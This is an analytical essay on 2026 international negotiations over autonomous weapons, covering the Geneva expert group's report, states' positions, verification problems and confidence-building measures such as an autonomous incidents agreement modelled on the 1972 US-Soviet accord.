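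The description covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those steps. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the designer's purpose or the system's primary function, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A test of purpose would let a manufacturer avoid the rules by calling a drone piloted even if it can complete a mission alone, as Anduril's Altius can.

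An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That wording would cover a server that picks targets for fifty simple drones.

The description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group that the attack's planners have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have spotted. If they name only a class of targets and the system chooses among its members, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The US directive makes much the same distinction, and neither text specifies what happens if the formation scatters before the drones arrive. In den Bosch gave his explanation as a statement in the meeting, so a state could later argue that it carries less weight than the report.

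France told the preparatory committee that the prohibitions were clear, while Brazil said that the group had diluted them. The ICRC regretted that the final text did not retain a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The July draft had included one in a paragraph on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate, and the ICRC (2026) had singled out that paragraph in its August comments.

Of the prohibitions, that ban would have done the most to prevent accidents, because an army that had never tested a munition in snow could hardly claim to anticipate its effects there. Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only obligations that a state already has. On that reading, the prohibitions add little, because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and accidents are unintended.

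### Control and human judgment

Delegates spent much of the last week on the order of a few words. Earlier drafts required "human judgment and control", and the final report requires "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Israel argued that the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan replied that the new one could suggest that a machine could control itself. China also preferred the old order and wanted human control at the core of the provision. The United States had rejected the term "human control" in March and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

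States disagreed about whether people must be able to intervene after launch. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence crew has only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway answered that the proposal didn't require constant control. It read the wording to mean that people must be able to act on a new judgment when the law requires one because circumstances have changed.

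Italy told the preparatory committee that under the final text people may exercise control directly or indirectly. A munition with no radio link can therefore comply if its users set suitable limits before launch. The rule is realistic for a war with heavy jamming, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on how tight those limits are and how well the army tested the munition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which doesn't always require direct control of the weapon. For example, a commander who sends a munition over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes controls its effects fairly well without a communications link, while one who has a live video link to 200 drones over a city may not control their effects well.

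### Limits on targets, time and area

The draft under discussion on 1 September listed ways for people to limit a weapon's effects, including by type of target, duration and geographical area, but as the ICRC pointed out, it contained no numbers. Without them, an army could call missions with very different risks "limited", because a munition's exposure to civilians grows with both time and area. Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every two hours, and the munition's software wrongly flags 1 percent of them. A munition searching 10 square kilometres for one hour would encounter about 5 civilian vehicles and raise 0.05 false alarms on average. One searching 100 square kilometres for six hours would encounter about 300 and raise 3.

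China wanted to keep only the limit on target types. It argued that lawfulness depends on distinguishing targets and taking precautions, and that how armies do both can vary from battle to battle. Israel wanted the text to present all the limits as examples that states may use where appropriate. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of attacks, which he had removed because the phrase "scale of operation" seemed to cover it. A separate limit would have been clearer, since capping the number of attacks limits the harm from an undetected flaw.

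The final report probably retains, in some form, the limits on targets, duration and scope that states agreed to in 2023. No delegation listed them among what had been lost when it reviewed the report. The ICRC still concluded that the report mostly recalls general principles and lacks the specific guidance that developers and users need.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian lorry becomes a lawful target if it carries ammunition, but it may have delivered the ammunition and returned to civilian use by the time a munition locates it, and a camera can't detect that change.

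### What states cut in the last two days

On 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some states had rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken states' existing duties. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland called the new draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable.

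The group nevertheless made further cuts before adopting the report the next night, and both countries accepted the result. In the following days, delegations named four main losses:

- requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable
- a new legal review after someone modifies a weapon
- a person's authorisation before a weapon makes material changes to its own mission or targets
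- references to ethics.

Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations it did not name. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons. Turkey was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before adoption, so the rule on authorising changes was probably removed that evening.

These cuts show how requiring consensus makes reports less ambitious. A state that opposes a paragraph can threaten to block the whole report, but states that want the paragraph have less leverage because blocking the report would leave them with nothing.

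Some objections had merit. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Other delegations asked how predictable a weapon would have to be and suggested adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed writing the substance of these terms into other paragraphs. For traceability, states would keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a weapon had done. A rule on logs would be easier to follow than one on "traceability", and investigators need logs to find out why a weapon attacked the wrong target.

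States had a similar dispute over testing. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted "realistic" simulations, while Britain wanted simulations only when necessary. The chair had also dropped the word "variable" before "environments", and the researchers warned that this would allow an army to test in a narrow range of conditions unlike those of actual use. According to France, the final report lacks the technical characteristics of tests.

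The draft of 2 September also called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. The next day, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, shortened this paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. Because the mechanisms were internal, an army might never have learned of a fault that another army had found in the same drone.

### Accidents that the elements leave out

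| How the accident happens | What the September elements offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects | Predictability, reliability and detailed test requirements |
| Operators trust a wrong output | A call to reduce bias | Rules on displays and time for checks |
| A munition keeps searching after conditions change | Direct or indirect control, and probably limits on time and area | A cap on attacks, and human approval of changes to the mission |
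| An update gives a whole fleet the same flaw | General duties to follow the law | A new review after modification |
| An army repeats another army's accident | Human responsibility that nobody can transfer to a machine | Logs and shared findings |
| Targeting software proposes a school | Nothing, if a person approves the strike | Checks on old data and on review time |
| Opposing systems respond to each other | Nothing specific | Shared limits, and a way to explain accidents |

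The description leaves a gap on decision-support systems because it excludes a program like Maven whenever a person approves each strike. Even if states had turned every paragraph of the July draft into binding law, it would not have covered the records and software behind the strike on the school in Minab. The UN holds separate informal talks on other military uses of AI, but they have no mandate to negotiate rules.

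The elements also omit interaction between opposing systems, because they build on humanitarian law, which governs how each side conducts its own attacks. Two navies could each test their drone boats, limit the search area and keep a commander responsible, and the boats could still provoke one another in a strait. States have traditionally handled such risks through incident agreements rather than weapons treaties.

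The elements do little about fratricide either. A rule that protects civilians also gives friendly troops some protection if it makes the weapon more accurate or ends its search sooner. But a munition could pass a legal review without anyone checking whether it recognises an ally's vehicles.

### The November mandate and the positions behind it

The review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

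Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reports that Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

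**Russia** told the preparatory committee that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for extra preventive limits. It said autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits in November by dragging out the talks.

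**The United States** also opposes a binding agreement, but it asked for more detailed work than Russia did. It proposed more meeting days, legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. As in its own directive, it rejects any single threshold for human control, arguing that the right level depends on the setting. That argument is sound for approval rules but weaker against a duty to test a weapon in the conditions where an army will use it, because the tests would vary with the weapon.

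**China** says it supports continuing to develop rules, provided states agree on them by consensus. In September it did not tell the committee whether those rules should be binding. During the drafting it proposed that designers build in ways to deactivate a weapon or make it self-destruct "as needed".

Israel considers existing humanitarian law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. It holds that people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage.

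Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, was the most explicit. It said that the group's work should be neither a step towards nor the basis for a binding instrument. It also insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

**The states seeking a treaty** argued that the group had finished its job and that more discussion would settle nothing. Brazil spoke for 47 of them and Algeria for the convention's African parties. A similar statement had 42 supporters at the session a year earlier (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. That would be enough under majority voting but not under consensus.

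Among these states, Norway and Switzerland would combine binding rules with guidelines or political commitments. This could work well for preventing accidents, because a protocol could require realistic tests and leave the details to a separate guide. Experts could then revise the guide as the technology changes.

The ICRC wants a binding protocol that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. ICRC (2026) recommends the ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, neither of which was in the July draft.

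An open mandate can still produce binding law. In 2002 the parties told a group to negotiate an instrument on explosives left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. Norway recommends copying the expert meetings that supported those talks. But clearing old shells didn't require any state to give up a weapon it hoped to use, so the precedent is encouraging on procedure but is weak evidence of whether Russia or the United States will agree.

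### Votes, declarations and summits

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 161 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in 2024, and the United States and Israel joined them in 2025. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW. The ICRC describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument. These votes show broad support for rules, but a government that votes for a general call may still object to a specific limit on its own weapons.

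The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers more kinds of system than the Geneva elements because it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states say they will test systems for well-defined uses throughout their service life, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-risk applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

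On paper, the declaration addresses several causes of accidents that the Geneva elements don't. But it isn't binding, and endorsing states don't have to show anyone their results. It also sets no minimum number of trials or maximum error rate, so a state could say it had kept the pledge whether it ran 30 trials or 30,000.

Summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 produced similar texts. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China both declined. The document affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Much of this resembles the declaration that the United States had launched three years earlier, so a state's support for such a pledge can evidently end with a change of government.

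### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than 100 states supported a new treaty in November, according to LB.ua. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states agreed by consensus.

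Singapore told the preparatory committee that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum, because competing forums could deepen divisions. The Philippines in effect answered both concerns by saying that autonomous weapons affect everyone and that the great powers should not be the main decision-makers.

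The record of the cluster munitions treaty supports both sides. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by the end of 2023. But the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, including some that the United States supplied to Ukraine. The treaty removed many weapons, but mostly from states that were unlikely to fight a major war.

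An outside treaty on autonomous weapons would help prevent some accidents, but it would do almost nothing to stop an American and a Chinese system from provoking each other near Taiwan. An army that tests its munitions in snow and limits how long they can search for targets will kill fewer of its own soldiers and fewer civilians, whatever its rivals do. If many members bought weapons under the same test rules, even manufacturers in countries that had not joined would have a reason to meet them.

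Allies of the United States share airspace and air defences with American forces, so a strict treaty would also have to specify whether members may rely on a system that breaks its rules. The cluster munitions treaty allows members to take part in operations with non-members. A similar clause would make it easier for NATO countries to join, but it would leave their troops exposed to accidents with the systems the treaty was meant to restrict.

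A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the best candidate for a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, because it could stigmatize these weapons even among states that don't join. Testing standards are better negotiated within the CCW, which includes the states that build most autonomous weapons and where the United States has offered to discuss how it applies the law. Leaving the CCW talks now would give up that discussion just as the negotiating group has a mandate to produce a result. After 2028, the case for waiting will be much weaker if the group has again removed every provision that would require an army to change what it does.

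If a few states block consensus in Geneva, supporters of the text could also take it to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. Russia has never joined the treaty, but China, which abstained in the vote, joined in 2020.

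## Incident agreements, pledges and verification

States that adopt any agreement on autonomous weapons will want to verify that their rivals keep it. Verification worked fairly well for missiles because inspectors could count and measure them. Limits on autonomy are harder to verify because they apply mostly to software, which outsiders can't see.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, so the check did not depend on what the Soviet Union declared.

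A drone gives off no such sign of its autonomy. Suppose an inspector visits a hangar on Monday and confirms that every drone waits for a person to approve its target. On Tuesday the army installs an update that removes the approval step without changing the hardware. Even an inspector who could copy the software might not learn enough, because methods for working out what a neural network has learned don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

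Opening the software to inspectors is also dangerous for the country that owns it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in the Texas National Security Review, cite a general problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified. A state has to be open enough to prove that it is complying, but this openness may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Recognition software is especially vulnerable because a rival with a copy could look for patterns that fool it.

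### What different checks can reveal

The simplest check is to watch how a weapon behaves. Other navies can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance, answers radio calls and stays out of a closed area. They learn little about what it would do in a war, because its software can hold separate rules for wartime. But behaviour in ordinary use is harder to fake than behaviour in a staged test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

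Logs can record what a weapon detected, what it attacked and when a person approved the attack. To prove later that nobody has edited a log, an army can give its rival a hash of the file straight after the mission. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. In a dispute, the army hands over the log and the rival recomputes the hash to check that it matches. A match doesn't prove that the log was accurate when it was written, because a program can record an approval that nobody gave. A munition that explodes also destroys its log unless it has already transmitted it.

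Inspectors could examine a random sample of weapons. If a state has secretly altered a tenth of its drones and inspectors examine 30, the chance that they pick at least one altered drone is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. But if the army can restore the approved software on every drone the night before the inspection, they will find no altered drones however many they examine. Inspections are therefore better suited to limits on hardware, such as a rule that every munition must carry a mechanical timer that cuts its motor. Removing thousands of timers and putting them back takes much longer than a software update.

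States could also tell each other how they test their weapons. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compare this option to US policy on legal reviews of weapons. The United States urges other countries to conduct strict reviews but doesn't share its own. Rivals could spot obvious gaps in a published test method, such as a lack of trials in snow, but an army might not follow the method it publishes. Sharing methods could also help a rival test better and so field more effective weapons. Between countries at peace, an unreliable weapon is probably more dangerous than an effective one, but a government that expects a war soon may disagree.

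Technical attestation would let a state prove which program its drone is running without revealing the program. A security chip computes a hash of the software when the drone starts and signs the hash with a secret key. An inspector compares the result with a hash the state registered earlier. A match shows that the registered program is running but not what that program does, so an examiner trusted by both sides would have to study it first. A state could cheat by fitting a second computer that does the real targeting, or by changing the list of targets that the program reads. Each side would also have to trust a chip in the other side's hands. No arms control agreement has relied on this method.

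All five checks are weak against a state determined to hide autonomous functions until a war. Watching behaviour is the most useful check for preventing accidents in peacetime, because it needs no access to secrets and the other side can see a breach when it happens. The United States and the Soviet Union based a 1972 agreement on this principle.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, their aircraft passed dangerously close, and both sides made threatening movements against each other. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated the talks as a practical matter and kept politics out of them.

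According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement's main rules require each side to:

- avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations
- keep surveillance ships at a safe distance
- use international signals when manoeuvring close together
- refrain from simulating attacks, launching objects towards the other side's ships or shining lights on their bridges
- give three to five days' notice, as a rule, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

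Complaints go through naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet every year to review what happened. In 1973 the two countries also promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

The annual reviews continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review existed to deal with such violations, and the Americans went, though they declined the usual lavish social programme.

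John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He gave no figures and was praising his own navy's work. But he was speaking during a tense period of the Cold War, so better relations can't easily explain the improvement.

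The agreement needed little verification because crews saw most breaches themselves and could record them. It didn't limit the number or type of weapons, so neither side had to open its ships to inspectors. Cheating also brought little advantage because a captain who harassed the other navy endangered his own crew and invited the same treatment.

Similar agreements have worked less well between the United States and China. The two countries signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that 45 years after the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, even the United States and Russia still hadn't settled the basic issue of whether to set fixed distances or rely on general rules of conduct. They were still meeting to discuss violations in July 2017, although the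 meetings had sometimes stopped for several years.

The 1972 rules also leave a gap for drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US surveillance drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. CNAS (2024) notes that this would have violated the agreement if the US aircraft had been crewed.

### An equivalent for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. It would set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near other countries' forces. States could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult when questions arise, perhaps through a hotline. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but it would have to be written down so that everyone knew what to expect.

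They also draw on maritime prize law, which from the 12th century onwards developed rules for warships and privateers (private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade). Captains were often out of contact with their governments for months, so the rules had to settle in advance which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews. A drone boat that loses its communications link similarly depends on rules set in advance.

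Ideally, breaking a rule would harm the state that breaks it. For example, an army that kills surrendering soldiers gives the remaining enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end. A comparable rule for drones would be never to fire first. A state could announce that its drone boats will shoot only if fired on, and if every state did this, nobody would gain by starting a fight.

Suppose countries A and B are at peace and have agreed to keep their uncrewed boats at least one nautical mile from each other's. A gives four days' notice that its boats will patrol a stretch of disputed water. One of them then meets a boat from B. Both are travelling at 20 knots on paths that cross at right angles, and they will collide unless one turns. The gap closes at about 28 knots, or one nautical mile every two minutes.

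At six nautical miles, about 13 minutes before they would collide, both boats broadcast that nobody is on board and that they will fire only if fired upon. At three miles, B's boat should turn away, because international collision rules generally require a powered vessel to give way to one crossing from its right, but a software fault keeps it on course. *COLREG*, a guide to these rules from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, explains that the other vessel may then manoeuvre on its own to avoid a collision. At two miles, with about four minutes left, A's boat turns and alerts its operators. They call B on the hotline, and B orders its boat to stop. The boats pass half a mile apart, and both sides have recorded the breach on radar.

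The hotline might be too slow to prevent a collision, because an officer has to answer, understand the problem and reach the right unit within four minutes. The boats therefore have to avoid the collision themselves. The hotline is more useful afterwards, when it can influence how the governments respond. If B's boat had instead hit a crewed ship and killed three sailors, B could say at once that its software had failed. It could back this up by ordering every other boat of that type to stop. A could see this on radar, and a country starting an attack would be reluctant to halt its own fleet.

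At the annual review, the two navies would compare their recordings to look for patterns, since one near miss proves little. If faults cause a breach in one in 100 encounters, as B claims, the chance of five or more in the next 100 is only about 0.3 percent. If A counts five, then probably either B's boats are less reliable than B claims or B is harassing A on purpose. A can ask for a change in either case.

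Even if two boats are bound by a promise to fire only in reply, one might mistake a flare for gunfire and shoot at the other, which would then shoot back. The agreement could limit each boat to one short burst before it withdraws, but this would make it harder for the boat to defend itself against a deliberate attack.

The main objection to an incidents agreement is that it may fail when it is most needed. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises suggest such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. An agreement would also lack one restraint that helped in 1972, because a navy that sends an uncrewed boat to harass a rival isn't risking its own sailors. The agreement could still prevent some crises from starting, since many of the encounters that lead to them happen in peacetime.

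The idea has attracted some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI that draw on the 1972 agreement. But the proposal is still undeveloped. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether it could work. One participant in the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

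### Pledges that people will decide on nuclear use

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement. The statement isn't binding, doesn't define "human control" and provides no way to verify compliance.

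Verification matters less for a pledge to keep weapons under human control than for most limits on weapons. Horowitz and Scharre argue that states would usually sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already did. A country that wants a person to control its own weapons has reason to keep that control whatever its rivals do.

A pledge of this kind rules out a "dead hand", a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one called Perimeter. Some strategists see an advantage in such systems, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Without one, leaders may feel pressure to launch before they lose the chance. But a fault in a dead hand could also cause an irreversible launch.

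The pledge offers less protection against false warnings, because people were already in charge during the Cold War alarms. A stronger pledge would also guarantee that officers can check a warning against each sensor separately.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest a further pledge not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, fighters or submarines. It wouldn't cover missiles, which never carry a crew. In 2021, they knew of no country that had fielded a nuclear-armed craft of this kind, so countries would give up little by making the pledge, although Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

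Governments have been less willing to accept a similar rule from the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those voting against, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore supported it. The resolution covers far more than the final decision to launch, which may explain some of the opposition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the US vote to a broader fear of global control over the technology.

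### The US-Chinese talks of 2026

The 2024 statement came from an earlier US administration. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested in May that President Trump and Xi reaffirm it. At their meeting in Beijing that month, the announced result on AI was a plan for a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state groups, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Trump said they had also discussed denuclearisation, but the Chinese foreign minister didn't mention nuclear arms control in his statement, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out.

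In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and also asks who will be at each end of the line. A drone boat ramming a patrol ship might not count as an incident, and if the person at one end handles computer intrusions, they might not know which naval officer to call.

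On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then gave two versions of their agreement: that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a person involved.

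The first would go beyond the published US directive and could rule out a munition that picks its own target without a radio link. The second would allow nearly every autonomous weapon, because a human general's order to begin an offensive would satisfy it, even if the munitions then chose every target.

China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The agreement therefore shows a shared interest but gives officers no rule to follow.

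Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Extending the September channel to incidents involving drones and naming a duty officer in each military would do more to prevent military accidents than repeating the Shenzhen formula. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

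### Other confidence-building measures

UNIDIR (2023) considers a blanket ban on military AI unrealistic and recommends looking for ways to reduce the risks instead. Several measures would require less trust than a ban.

**Notice of exercises.** A country could tell its neighbours before its navy tests a large group of drones. If the 30 drone boats that stopped off California in May 2025 had stopped in disputed water, a rival might have taken them for a blockade. Giving notice takes little effort in peacetime, but a government can use an announced exercise to prepare an attack, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

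**Closed areas.** States could keep autonomous systems out of a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. Other countries could usually see a breach. But accidents are most dangerous in areas that two countries both claim, where each may fear that staying out will weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such rules to work best where the countries already accept that an area is in dispute and have arrangements for avoiding clashes. A drone with jammed navigation might also enter by mistake, so a closed area needs a margin around it.

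States could use lights, paint or a radio signal to mark a vehicle as autonomous. A signal that nobody is on board would probably be clear enough, but one showing the vehicle's "level of autonomy" would not, because the same drone can switch between modes and even operators have misunderstood their own systems. States also have reasons to mark vehicles falsely. A boat marked as uncrewed may also attract more harassment, because a rival would know it could damage the boat without killing anyone.

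**Time limits and recall.** A recall signal can stop a whole fleet when someone discovers a flaw, but it fails if an enemy jams the link, and an enemy who copies the signal could disable every weapon at once. A timer that ends a munition's search has neither weakness. A 1907 treaty set a precedent by requiring drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Armies will resist a short limit because a loitering munition is useful partly for its ability to wait for a target.

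**Sharing accident data.** If one army learns that its drones mistake buses for launchers in fog, it should tell other users of the same software. Allies can share such findings most easily, as Israel did when it gave the US Army its data on the Patriot's timing error. A rival could use this information to fool the weapon. States could reduce this risk by waiting until they have fixed a fault and publishing only the type of failure, but other armies would remain exposed to the fault in the meantime.

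A ban on systems that target people would prevent some of the worst recognition errors, but armies would lose more from it than from closed areas or time limits. Breaches would also be hard to prove if armies encrypted their drones' software, which the Russians didn't do in Zaporizhzhia.

### Which measures are feasible

| Measure | Accident it addresses | Who must agree | Military cost | Would others see a breach? | Precedent |
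|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Drones that collide or provoke each other | Two rivals | Low | Usually | US-Soviet agreement, 1972 |
| Military hotline | An accident that looks like an attack | Two rivals | Very low | Yes, when nobody answers | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 |
| Human control of nuclear launches | A launch caused by a machine's fault | Nuclear-armed states | Low for most | No | US-Chinese statement, 2024 |
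| Exchange of test methods | Faults that poor tests miss | Any group of states | Low | Rarely | US policy on weapons reviews |
| Notice of exercises | Drones that appear without warning | Neighbours and rivals | Low | Yes | European agreement on large exercises, 1975 |
| Closed areas | Clashes in disputed places | States that operate there | Moderate | Usually | US-Soviet "special caution areas", 1989 |
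| Marking | Mistakes about whether a vehicle has a crew | States whose forces meet | Low in peace, high in war | A missing mark, but not always a false one | Lights and flags on ships |
| Time limits and recall | Munitions that search too long, and fleet-wide flaws | One state can start alone | Moderate | Sometimes | Rule on drifting mines, 1907 |
| Sharing accident data | The same fault in several armies | Allies first | Low among allies, high among rivals | Rarely | Israeli data on the Patriot, 1991 |
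| Ban on systems that target people | Attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers | As many states as possible | High | Sometimes | Landmine ban, 1997 |
| Limits on autonomy in software | Attacks that no person approved | The main military powers | High | Rarely | None |

Notice of exercises, a military hotline and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems are the most feasible measures between rivals. They cost little, two governments can start them without waiting for the other 126 parties in Geneva, and each side can see whether the other complies. They reduce the chance that a malfunction kills someone from another country or leads to retaliation, although they don't make any weapon more accurate.

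The nuclear pledge requires most governments to change very little, which makes it easy to accept but also means it prevents few accidents by itself. It is still worth having, since even a small reduction in the risk of an accidental nuclear launch is valuable. Participants in a discussion described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) thought such non-binding agreements could also build trust for later ones.

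Allies can adopt time limits and better tests without waiting for a rival, and these would do more than marking or closed areas to protect civilians and a country's own troops. Marking and closed areas are more useful as parts of an incidents agreement than alone, because states could use its reviews to settle what a signal meant or why a boat entered a closed area.

A ban on weapons that target people is worth pursuing for the stigma it could create, even though some breaches would go undetected and Russia and Ukraine are unlikely to accept it during their war. General limits on autonomy in software are the least feasible, since they would require the main military powers to give up a large advantage and trust one another with almost no way to verify compliance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the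 foreseeable future.

American and Chinese drone boats are probably the best place to begin, because both navies already have some experience with rules for encounters at sea. The two navies would need to keep meeting even when their governments are barely speaking, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1980.
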